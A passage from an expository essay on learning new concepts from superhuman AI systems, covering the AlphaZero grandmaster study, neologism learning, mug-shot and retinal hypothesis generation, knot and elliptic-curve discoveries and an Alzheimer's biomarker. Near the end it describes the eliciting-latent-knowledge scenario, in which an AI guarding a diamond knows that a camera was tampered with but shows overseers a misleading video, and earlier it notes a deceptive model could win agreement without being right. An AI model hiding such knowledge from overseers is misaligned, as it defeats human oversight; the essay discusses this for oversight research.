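| Layer 19, the end of the network's main part | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20, leading to the estimated result | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21, leading to the estimated result | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23, leading to the move probabilities | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

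The researchers treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. At layer 19, it was about 5 percent higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games, although the input ranks were almost equal. They conclude that the variety of the positions did not cause the difference.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because two sets of inputs can have the same rank and still differ in variety. Suppose a network turns each number x into the pair (x, x²). The inputs 1 and 1 have rank 1, and so do the inputs 1 and 2. The first set produces (1, 1) twice, which has rank 1, but the second produces (1, 1) and (2, 4), which have rank 2, even though the network has learned nothing. Running both sets of chess positions through a network with random weights would show how much of the 5 percent comes from the positions themselves. Without that comparison, the ranks are a reason to search in layers 19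 and 23, but the case for new knowledge depends mostly on the grandmasters' results.

### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

The acknowledgements in the 2023 version name the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had been one of McGrath's co-authors, so at least one of the four already knew AlphaZero's play well.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. In Phase 1, they had two hours to write down their moves and reasoning. In Phase 2, they spent an hour looking at the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In Phase 3, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3 at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the grandmaster's comments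 revealed faulty reasoning.

In one Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, with the plan of provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn and then retreating to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, against ordinary chess principles. If Black has moved the pawn, the black king is vulnerable and White is better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original square.

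Another puzzle from the same concept involves preparing to advance a pawn that protects White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept scored 0 out of 4 in Phase 1 and 2 out of 4 in Phase 3.

To interpret the concepts, the team looked for statistical links between them and named concepts. This one was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the resulting graph contained 29 percent of all possible links, an average of about 228 from each concept, so a link is weak evidence of what a concept is. The links do seem to be more than noise, since students that had learned one concept did better on concepts linked to it than on others.

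### Checking the results

All four grandmasters did better in Phase 3.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The changes here come from the raw counts. The published change for the fourth grandmaster is +6, which would fit 7 out of 16.

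Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches the table (11 more correct answers divided by 13 concepts), with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary by luck, so an average seven times as large as its standard error would be overwhelming evidence of a real improvement.

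The 0.12 can't be right if it is the standard error of this average. A grandmaster can only gain or lose whole puzzles, so the change for each concept is a whole number. The changes vary least if the two declines are −1 each, and the eight improvements are five of +2 and three of +1. These add up to 11, as they should, and they can also be divided among the grandmasters to match the table. The squares of the changes add up to 25, so the standard error is

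√[(25 − 11²/13) / (12 × 13)] ≈ 0.32.

Any other set of changes that fits the counts has a standard error at least this large. (The square of 0.32 is about 0.10, so the published figure might be a squared standard error, but this is only a guess.)

The average improvement is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, for a p-value of about 0.01. Even in this best case, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four. A cruder test counts only the direction of the changes. Of the ten concepts that changed, eight improved, and ten coin tosses would give at least eight heads 5.5 percent of the time. Comparing 13 out of 52 with 24 out of 51, as if all the puzzles were independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02.

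These figures already allow for differences in difficulty, because the team assigned the puzzles to phases at random, as Fisher drew lots for the cups of tea. The grandmasters probably improved, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

### The missing control group

Randomising the puzzles doesn't control for other changes between Phase 1 and Phase 3. By Phase 3, the grandmasters had practised on this kind of puzzle and had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's answers. They could have concluded that the answer was usually a quiet, unnatural-looking move and looked for such moves in every puzzle. That would have raised their scores even if they had learned none of the concepts.

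Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are arguably harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but a control group would have been a better answer. Other grandmasters could have spent Phase 2 studying AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on different concepts. If they had improved just as much in Phase 3, priming or practice would explain the result. The student networks had such a control, and it showed that some of their improvement was not specific to the concept they were taught.

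Finding enough grandmasters would be hard. Suppose priming alone raised the score from 25 to 36 percent and learning the concepts raised it to 47 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, each group would need to attempt about 250 puzzles in Phase 3. At 12 puzzles each, that is 21 grandmasters per group.

The team calls the study a proof of concept and says statistical conclusions would need a larger one. They chose grandmasters because they thought only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn something in M−H. The concepts could still be tested on a larger group of players just below that level, although they may need to be taught differently.

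### Agreeing with AlphaZero and playing better

The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not always the same as playing well. In one endgame, AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and would have given White a chance to make a mistake, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer one drawing move to another, but a person who tried to win would have lost a point in this study.

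The team tried to avoid such puzzles. They kept only positions where AlphaZero's evaluation agreed with the results of further games it played against itself and stayed stable along the line of moves shown to the grandmasters. They also removed endgames for which complete solutions exist, but they admit that at least one drawn position with several equally good moves remained.

Agreement with AlphaZero's moves can also underestimate what people learned. In Phase 3, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else, which counted as wrong. In one concept, AlphaZero valued space over material. A grandmaster found its move in a Phase 1 puzzle but rejected its move in a Phase 3 puzzle because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's line, the rook defending that pawn would be badly placed.

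A separately built chess program could score the same answers by how much each move improves or harms the player's prospects. If the grandmasters' scores improved, they would have learned something about chess, but if their moves only became more similar to AlphaZero's, they might just have learned to imitate it.

### What Go players learned

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for a decade, mostly without anyone extracting concept vectors. Besides evidence about particular moves, Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play improved after AlphaGo. The study covers real games by many players, so it avoids the AlphaZero experiment's problem of having only four participants.

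The players' improvement can't easily show what they learned. Anyone with a strong program can memorise its openings and play better for the first few dozen moves without understanding them. At about the same time, players also gained a program they could practise against whenever they liked, and good practice might help even if the program contained no new ideas. An overseer would therefore want to know whether the improvement extends to positions too unusual to memorise. The result makes it more plausible that grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero, but it doesn't identify a concept they learned.

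### Chess with shuffled pieces

Chess960, a chess variant, shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, which makes memorised openings useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to test whether a chess network's concepts carry over from ordinary chess. Their network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search, is as strong as a grandmaster at ordinary chess but closer to amateur level at Chess960.

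The researchers trained probes to recognise six human concepts in the network's activations for ordinary positions, then tested them on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960 games. For knight outposts, which are secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory, the accuracy of concept vectors found by contrast fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. For control of the centre, it fell only from 77.2 to 72.9 percent. Across all the concepts and types of probe, accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, less than the 10 to 20 percent given in the paper's summary.

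Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't grasp the concepts. But the concept vectors still scored between 71 and 77 percent on Chess960, where guessing would score 50, which suggests that much of the information they captured carried over. Part of the drop could also be due to the probes, which were trained only on ordinary positions and might have relied on cues absent from Chess960. The network's own poor results at Chess960 are better evidence that its knowledge is narrow.

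They also found that the concepts became harder to detect deeper in the network, where accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. They describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien. A simpler explanation is that the network has already used the concepts to choose a move and no longer needs to represent them. In AlphaZero, by contrast, McGrath and colleagues found that most human concepts stayed about equally easy to detect from the tenth layer onward. Neither result shows whether the deeper layers contain something that people could learn.

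The same test would be useful for AlphaZero's unnamed concepts. A grandmaster who had learned a general idea should be able to apply it in Chess960, but one who had only learned when AlphaZero makes certain moves in familiar openings might not.

### Giving a concept a new word

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for the concepts. With language models, researchers can add a new word for a concept that lacks one. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) traces this idea to a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who argued that understanding AI is a communication problem because people and machines each have concepts the other lacks.

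Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gemma, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. The team added a new word, put it into requests such as "Give me a … answer", and adjusted only that word's numbers until the model gave the desired kind of answer. They trained each word on 2,100 examples based on 700 questions.

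They then asked the model what the word meant. For a word that they had trained to produce wrong answers, it described answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful" content. Such a description might be made up, so the team tested it by putting the description into the request in place of the new word. If the answers changed in the same way, the description had captured at least some of what the word did. They measured the share of the gap that each closed:

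(score with the word or description − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score).

On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap for seven simple concepts, and long descriptions closed 83 percent. The best single-word synonym the model offered closed only 39 percent. The long descriptions failed in some cases. For a new word that made the model say "like" more often, the description closed 32 percent of the gap, while the word itself closed 103 percent.

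Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced one-sentence answers. The synonym would mean nothing to a person, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to the length of the training examples. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These synonyms show that a description can pass the substitution test without helping people, so an overseer who wants people to learn a concept has to test the description on people.

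The team also chose most of the concepts and could already name them, so the words did not reveal knowledge in M−H. The closest example to such knowledge was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can measure this property without being able to say what such answers have in common. With the new word, the model produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the request included five examples. The word captured something that the examples did not convey to the model, but the experiment didn't establish whether a person could learn it.

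### Learning through conversation

A language model could also teach a concept in conversation and adapt its explanations to the student. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would keep track of what a person knows and use that to help them understand the model. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, then designs puzzles to introduce a concept called "super_chess_37". They have not yet tested the proposal in an experiment.

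They recognise that such conversations would be hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are the same. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer. An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the student instead of the conversation. One group could talk to the model about the concept and another about something else, and then both could solve the same new puzzles. This comparison would work even if the conversations couldn't be repeated.

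A separate source would still have to supply the right answers. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool for a model that tries to deceive people. Such a model could make people agree with it more often without making them right more often, and this would count as success on a test of agreement.

Explanations can also be tested before anyone tries to learn from them. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) score an explanation of a chess move by how well the motifs it describes generalise to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly, because they often described superficial features of the board. The paper's method, BinProp, has the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another. A similar contrast produced AlphaZero's concept vectors, but BinProp gives its results in ordinary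 language. BinProp nearly tripled the average score without further training, and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

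## From an unexplained prediction to a scientific finding

BinProp's motifs are in ordinary language, so people can check them on new games without the model that found them. When a network predicts an outcome for unknown reasons, scientists likewise want a named feature that other people can measure.

Suppose the seed network still predicts sprouting better than the gardeners after researchers have accounted for seed size and everything else gardeners look at. The photographs must then contain some further cue. The researchers compare seeds with high and low scores, and someone notices that the high-scoring ones have duller coats. People who have never seen the network's scores then rate how dull other seeds' coats are, and the researchers check whether these ratings predict which seeds sprout. Before that check, the researchers have hardly any evidence that dullness is the cue, only that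 there is one.

### Judges and mug shots

The most complete example of this sequence comes from a study of judges in the United States, who decide within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan trained models to predict these decisions using data on 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

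One model used the criminal charge and the defendant's record, age and gender. The other was a network that used only the mug shot. Together they reached an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone reached 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the face accounts for 0.125 of the 0.280 gained over guessing, or 45 percent of what the models could predict. By another measure, the share is about 27 percent.

Judges jailed about 23 percent of all defendants. The detention rate differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest scores from the mug-shot network and the quarter with the lowest, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. The first gap is larger partly because that comparison leaves out the middle half of the scores, whereas the second includes everyone, but the face still mattered much more than expected.

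Ludwig and Mullainathan kept all of a person's arrests in the same part of the data, the same safeguard as for patients with several X-rays. They also set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the paper, so that they could not choose a model that happened to do well on them. The main results held up on those cases.

### What known features leave unexplained

The network might only have rediscovered that judges treat men and women differently or react to skin colour. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore collected ratings of each face for skin tone and for four impressions that psychologists had already linked to people's decisions: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness.

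No such list is ever complete, so they also asked people to guess. Each person saw pairs of real mug shots, matched for gender, race and approximate age, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They earned money for right answers and learned the answer after each pair. A guess reflects whatever the person noticed, including things they couldn't put into words. The guesses were right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

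Demographics, impressions and guesses together explained 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. Some or all of the other 77.7 percent could have been error, so the researchers checked whether the network's score still predicted the judges' decisions after accounting for all the known features. A score 10 points higher went with a detention rate 7.0 points higher before that adjustment and 6.2 points higher after it.

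The network's score explained 3.3 percent of the variation in the decisions, compared with 1.6 percent for demographics and impressions together and 0.25 percent for the guesses. These figures are small because judges are hard to predict, but with 9,604 test cases they are not due to chance. At this point Ludwig and Mullainathan had good evidence that something in the mug shots was related to judges' decisions and was not on the usual list, but they did not know what it was.

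### Faces that differ as little as possible

The usual tool for investigating an unexplained prediction is a saliency map. When the researchers tried one on a network that estimates age, it highlighted nearly the whole face, because age shows almost everywhere. A saliency map also doesn't show how a feature would have to change to raise the score. It can highlight the jaw, for example, without showing whether a wider or a narrower jaw raises the score.

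Comparing real mug shots isn't much better, since any two faces differ in many ways that don't affect the judge's decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead made pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. They first trained a generator, a network that produces artificial mug shots, against a second network that learned to distinguish them from real ones. The generator represents each face by a list of coordinates, and nearby lists give similar faces. They then started from a random face and changed its coordinates in small steps, each in the direction that raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention.

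Changing the pixels directly would have been simpler, but the image would soon have stopped looking like a face. Making the changes in the generator's coordinates avoids this, but it misses anything the generator can't produce. In one pair of faces, the predicted chance of detention was 13 percent for one and 41 percent for the other.

The researchers first tested the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. Viewers saw pairs of faces that differed in predicted age, without being told what the difference was. The viewers picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

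Fifty-four viewers each guessed which face in each of 50 pairs had the higher detention risk, and learned the answer after each guess. They began close to chance, but their accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points within 20 pairs and reached 67 percent after 30. The answers came from the network, so the viewers had learned to predict the network, which is not the same as predicting judges.

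### Why the researchers did not name the features themselves

When the viewers described the differences they had seen, nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan left this step to outsiders to avoid what they call the Rorschach test problem. If they had interpreted the pairs themselves, nobody could have told whether their idea came from the network or from their own imagination. They also had three research assistants who didn't know the findings sort the descriptions into categories. Grooming came up almost as often among viewers who had seen mostly different pairs from one another, so the answer didn't depend on a few odd images.

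Agreement among viewers is still limited evidence, because grooming may be the easiest thing to notice in a mug shot, and people might mention it regardless of what the network had learned. The next step addressed this by having a separate group of 343 people rate more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Faces with higher ratings had lower predicted chances of detention, and the relationship hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the known features.

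To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of one jailed and one released defendant who looked equally well-groomed and had similar skin tone. The network couldn't use grooming to tell them apart, so the artificial faces it produced differed mainly in other ways. This time, about 22 percent of the viewers' comments were about a fuller or heavier face. Ratings of real mug shots again confirmed that the feature was connected to the network's predictions.

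Both features also predicted judges' decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the quarter with the heaviest faces than for the quarter with the thinnest.

The evidence that heavy faces are a new factor is much stronger than the evidence for grooming. When the analysis included all the known features and both new ones, the effect of a heavy face was almost unchanged (−0.022 per point on the rating scale, compared with −0.023 on its own). The effect of grooming fell by half, from −0.020 to −0.010, with a standard error of 0.005, so its p-value is about 0.05. Part of the grooming effect probably comes from features that psychologists had already studied. For example, well-groomed people also look more competent.

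Naming two features also left much of the network's knowledge unnamed. Adding them to the known features raised the explained share of the variation in its predictions from 22 to 27 percent. All the named features together explained 2.2 percent of the variation in the judges' actual decisions, and adding the network's score raised this to 3.9 percent. Ludwig and Mullainathan could have repeated the procedure to look for a third feature. But they acknowledge that it can't produce an entirely new concept, as gravity once was, because people have to do the naming. If AlphaZero has entirely new concepts, comparing pairs won't be enough to find them.

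### Whether lawyers already knew

The viewers had little experience with courts, so the researchers also questioned 15 people who worked for a public defender's office or a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, they talked about criminal records and misunderstandings of the law, and the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at mug shots, a few brought up grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

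These practitioners guessed about as well as the network. In 360 cases, their guesses explained 1.65 percent of the variation in judges' decisions and the network's score explained 1.66 percent. Together they explained 3.38 percent, slightly more than the sum. If both had relied on the same cues, combining them would have added little. The guesses and the score therefore each seem to have contained information that the other lacked, although 360 cases are too few to be sure.

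### A model of judges, not of defendants

The network learned from judges' decisions, so it predicts what judges do. Ludwig and Mullainathan liken predicting behaviour from faces to phrenology and say they are not claiming to do it. A county that used the network to decide whom to jail would only be automating its judges' reactions to faces.

Judges might still be right to react this way if faces indicated risk. Among released defendants, the network's score correlated with rearrest. But rearrest depends partly on the police, who may react to faces as judges do, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

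Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore estimated how strongly the mug-shot score would have to be connected with rearrest risk to explain its link with jailing. The jailing rate rose 6.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in predicted rearrest risk, and 7.0 points for every 10-point increase in the mug-shot score. If the face mattered only as a sign of risk, a score 10 points higher would have to mean a rearrest rate 11.4 points higher. Among released defendants, the difference was 6.1 points, so it would have to be 28.8 points among jailed defendants, nearly five times as much, for the average over all defendants to reach 11.4. The researchers consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake.

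Grooming and heavy faces may not themselves cause judges to decide differently, because the two features might reflect something else, such as drug use, poor mental health or poverty. The association remained after the researchers accounted for ratings of these factors. In a laboratory experiment, they altered artificial faces at random and asked people to decide as if they were judges. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Random alteration rules out hidden differences between real defendants as an explanation, but the participants weren't judges and nobody went to jail. The researchers suggest a field experiment that would vary how clearly a judge can see the defendant in video hearings.

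### Telling sex from the retina

The right answer is less ambiguous for some medical images than for a judge's decision. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina, with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had not known that there was a visible difference. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

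Others soon did, with lower scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93, and their network was right 78.6 percent of the time on photographs from another source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of 0.80 on 135,667 images from a mixed population of eye patients. The scores may have dropped because disease hides some of the differences, or because part of the original success depended on one collection of images, as with some of the shortcuts in X-rays. But an AUC of 0.80 on so many images is still far above chance.

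In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what the networks had picked up by studying heat maps of a trained network's decisions. According to the team's conference poster, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023), this gave them 14 testable hypotheses about the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They tested all 14 on a separate set of images, found significant differences between men's and women's eyes in nine, and tested those nine again on a third set, where five held up. In men's eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

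Because the team used new images at each stage, a misleading heat map could not make a false hypothesis pass. If all nine hypotheses had been false and independent, the chance of five or more passing would have been only about 1 in 30,000. But the hypotheses were not independent, since a longer network of vessels usually has more branches, so the five findings may reflect only two or three separate differences.

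The team then taught the differences to ophthalmologists. The study's abstract, reprinted in MindBlog's *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (2023), reports that before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. Training improved the ophthalmologists' scores by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. They had to identify the patient's actual sex, not just agree with the machine as the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study did, so they had learned something about eyes.

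Ophthalmologists had already predicted sex from retinal photographs without training a network on images. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that measurements such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of about 0.78. Women's eyes had higher green and blue intensities, which fits the finding that the area around the disc is darker in men.

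That AUC is well below the 0.93 and 0.97 that networks have achieved, although the studies used different people. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive. The five differences between men's and women's eyes are real, but the networks may not rely on them, and there may be others to find.

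The same team has since trained networks on retinal photographs from patients with diabetic retinopathy. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that these networks matched or beat earlier ones trained on small datasets, even though they had fewer images. The team suggests that the disease may affect men's and women's eyes differently. This is a reasonable lead, but a better starting network or cleaner photographs could also explain the result.

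### A false conjecture about knots

In mathematics, the last step can be a proof. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Alex Davies and colleagues, 2021). Mathematicians who suspect a connection between two kinds of quantity generate many examples and train a network to predict one from the other. If the network succeeds, they find out which inputs most influenced its predictions and use those to form a conjecture.

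Davies and colleagues applied this to knots, which mathematicians define as closed loops in space. Each knot has a signature σ, an even whole number that stays the same however one moves the loop without cutting it. The space around most knots also has a natural curved geometry with a definite volume. Mathematicians knew of no strong connection between the signature and this geometry, but a neural network predicted the signature from a list of geometric quantities far better than chance.

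Three of those quantities turned out to matter most. They describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot: a length λ for going once along it, and the two parts of a complex number μ for going once around it. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a single number,

slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part. If λ is 10 and μ is 1 + i, the slope is 5. The signature is usually close to half the slope, so in this case it should be somewhere near 2.5. The team's first conjecture put a limit on the error:

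|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

with the same constants c₁ and c₂ for every knot. Several large datasets supported it. It was false, and the team themselves found the knots that break it by constructing them for the purpose. They then proved a weaker statement,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³,

where r is the injectivity radius, a number that is small when the space contains a very short closed loop. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the permitted error grows by a factor of 125. The corrected formula therefore allows large errors for exactly the kind of knot that the datasets had hardly included.

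The network's success had been good evidence of a connection, and the connection was real, but the first description of it was mistaken. An older example from He and colleagues shows how long a false pattern can last. If we count the odd primes in order, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are at least as numerous as those that leave 1 until we reach 26,861, so checking every prime up to 20,000 would reveal no exception.

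### Murmurations of elliptic curves

The discovery by He and colleagues began with an unsurprising prediction. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Its rank is 0 if only finitely many pairs of fractions solve the equation, and 1 or more if infinitely many do. Nobody has a proven method for calculating the rank of every curve.

It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime p, which means that both sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by p. For p = 3, the right side of the equation above always leaves 0, and the left side leaves 0 when y is 0 or 2. With three choices for x, that makes six solutions. The number

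aₚ = p − (number of solutions modulo p)

is therefore −3. Mathematicians have long believed that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, and so lower values of aₚ.

The researchers trained a simple logistic regression model to predict the rank from the values of aₚ for many primes. Its precision was 96.1 percent on equal numbers of rank 0 and rank 1 curves. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture already implied that the rank could be estimated from these values, so the researchers learned nothing new from the result alone. But it meant that the lists of aₚ must differ systematically between ranks, so the obvious next step was to compare the averages for each rank.

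Here are some of the averages for the 446 families of related curves whose conductor, a measure of a curve's complexity, is between 200 and 400.

| Prime p | Average aₚ, even rank | Average aₚ, odd rank |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 29 | 0.039 | −0.974 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 67 | −1.648 | 0.316 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

The two columns swap signs and then swap back, although on the usual view the odd-rank averages should have stayed negative. Plotted over many primes, the averages form two waves that mirror each other. The discoverers called these patterns murmurations, after the movements of starling flocks.

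The best early evidence that the waves were real was that they recurred in other curves. The researchers plotted the waves for curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 20,000 to 40,000. The ranges share no curves, but the peaks and crossings were in the same places once the primes were rescaled in proportion to the conductors. A peak at primes near 1,000 in the first range would be near 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. Noise in one set of curves would not predict the peaks in another. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, also produced the wave without using the curves' ranks.

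More elaborate tools were less useful. Saliency curves and convolutional networks also detect the murmurations, but they mostly pick up Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already used to predict rank. An overseer who looked only at the strongest signal would have concluded that the models had learned nothing new. Experts had studied the same database for years, and according to He and colleagues, people could have seen the murmurations in the data available to Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer in the 1950s.

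Proofs have come more slowly, and the first ones cover objects other than elliptic curves. Martin (2025), in *Variations on murmurations*, credits Nina Zubrilina with proving that murmurations exist for a large class of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms don't come from such curves, so a theorem about the average over all the forms doesn't prove the pattern for elliptic curves. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that the proofs rely on trace formulas, which can calculate such averages for modular forms and similar objects but not for elliptic curves alone.

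As late as 2024, Alex Cowan wrote in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* that there was not even a heuristic prediction for the original waves. His paper derived murmurations for elliptic curves, but it assumed other unproved conjectures and sorted the curves by height (the size of the numbers in their equations) instead of by conductor. In November 2026, *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* stated that nobody had yet proved an explicit formula for the waves in elliptic curves. Mathematicians can therefore plot the pattern and predict it in new data, but they can only partly explain it.

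### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Researchers have begun to look for findings inside large models trained on biological data. In January 2026, the AI company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It analyzes a version of Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA, that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood.

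When cells die, fragments of their DNA end up in the blood. Pleiades reads the sequence of these fragments and their methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the model to rely mainly on methylation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its last layer and found that nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect the disease, and that all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

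Sparse autoencoders can produce convincing features from random networks, so this alone would be weak evidence, and the researchers used it only as a lead. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 measures in all, and used data from 81 people to select 11. They built a simple classifier from those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. This test doesn't depend on whether the autoencoder described Pleiades correctly. For comparison, they built classifiers in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

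| Information used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but its interval begins only slightly above 0.5. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so 25 people are too few to show that length is the better marker.

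The combined classifier failed to detect Parkinson's disease in another dataset, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. It could also mean that the classifier doesn't work on blood samples from that source. Testing it on Alzheimer's patients and healthy people from the same source would help distinguish these explanations.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease. The researchers tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person. This removes any difference that shifts all regions equally, but not differences in handling that affect some regions more than others.

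GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89 percent in clinical groups. The model may use much more than fragment length to make those predictions, so the finding about fragment length needs its own tests, however well the whole model performs. Goodfire described validation in larger groups as under way. Even if the classifier passes, laboratory work would have to establish why Alzheimer's would change the length of DNA fragments in the blood.

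## What can be tested when nobody has the right answers

Doctors can eventually find out which patients have Alzheimer's disease, so researchers can measure how accurate a blood test for it is. Other questions can't be checked this way, either because the answer is lost or because people can't judge the problems the system works on. An overseer could ask the system what it knows, but would need a reason to believe the reply.

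### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show under each plan it considers. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. But to predict that video correctly, the system must also have predicted the tampering. It therefore has the information people need, and the problem is getting it to report that information. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

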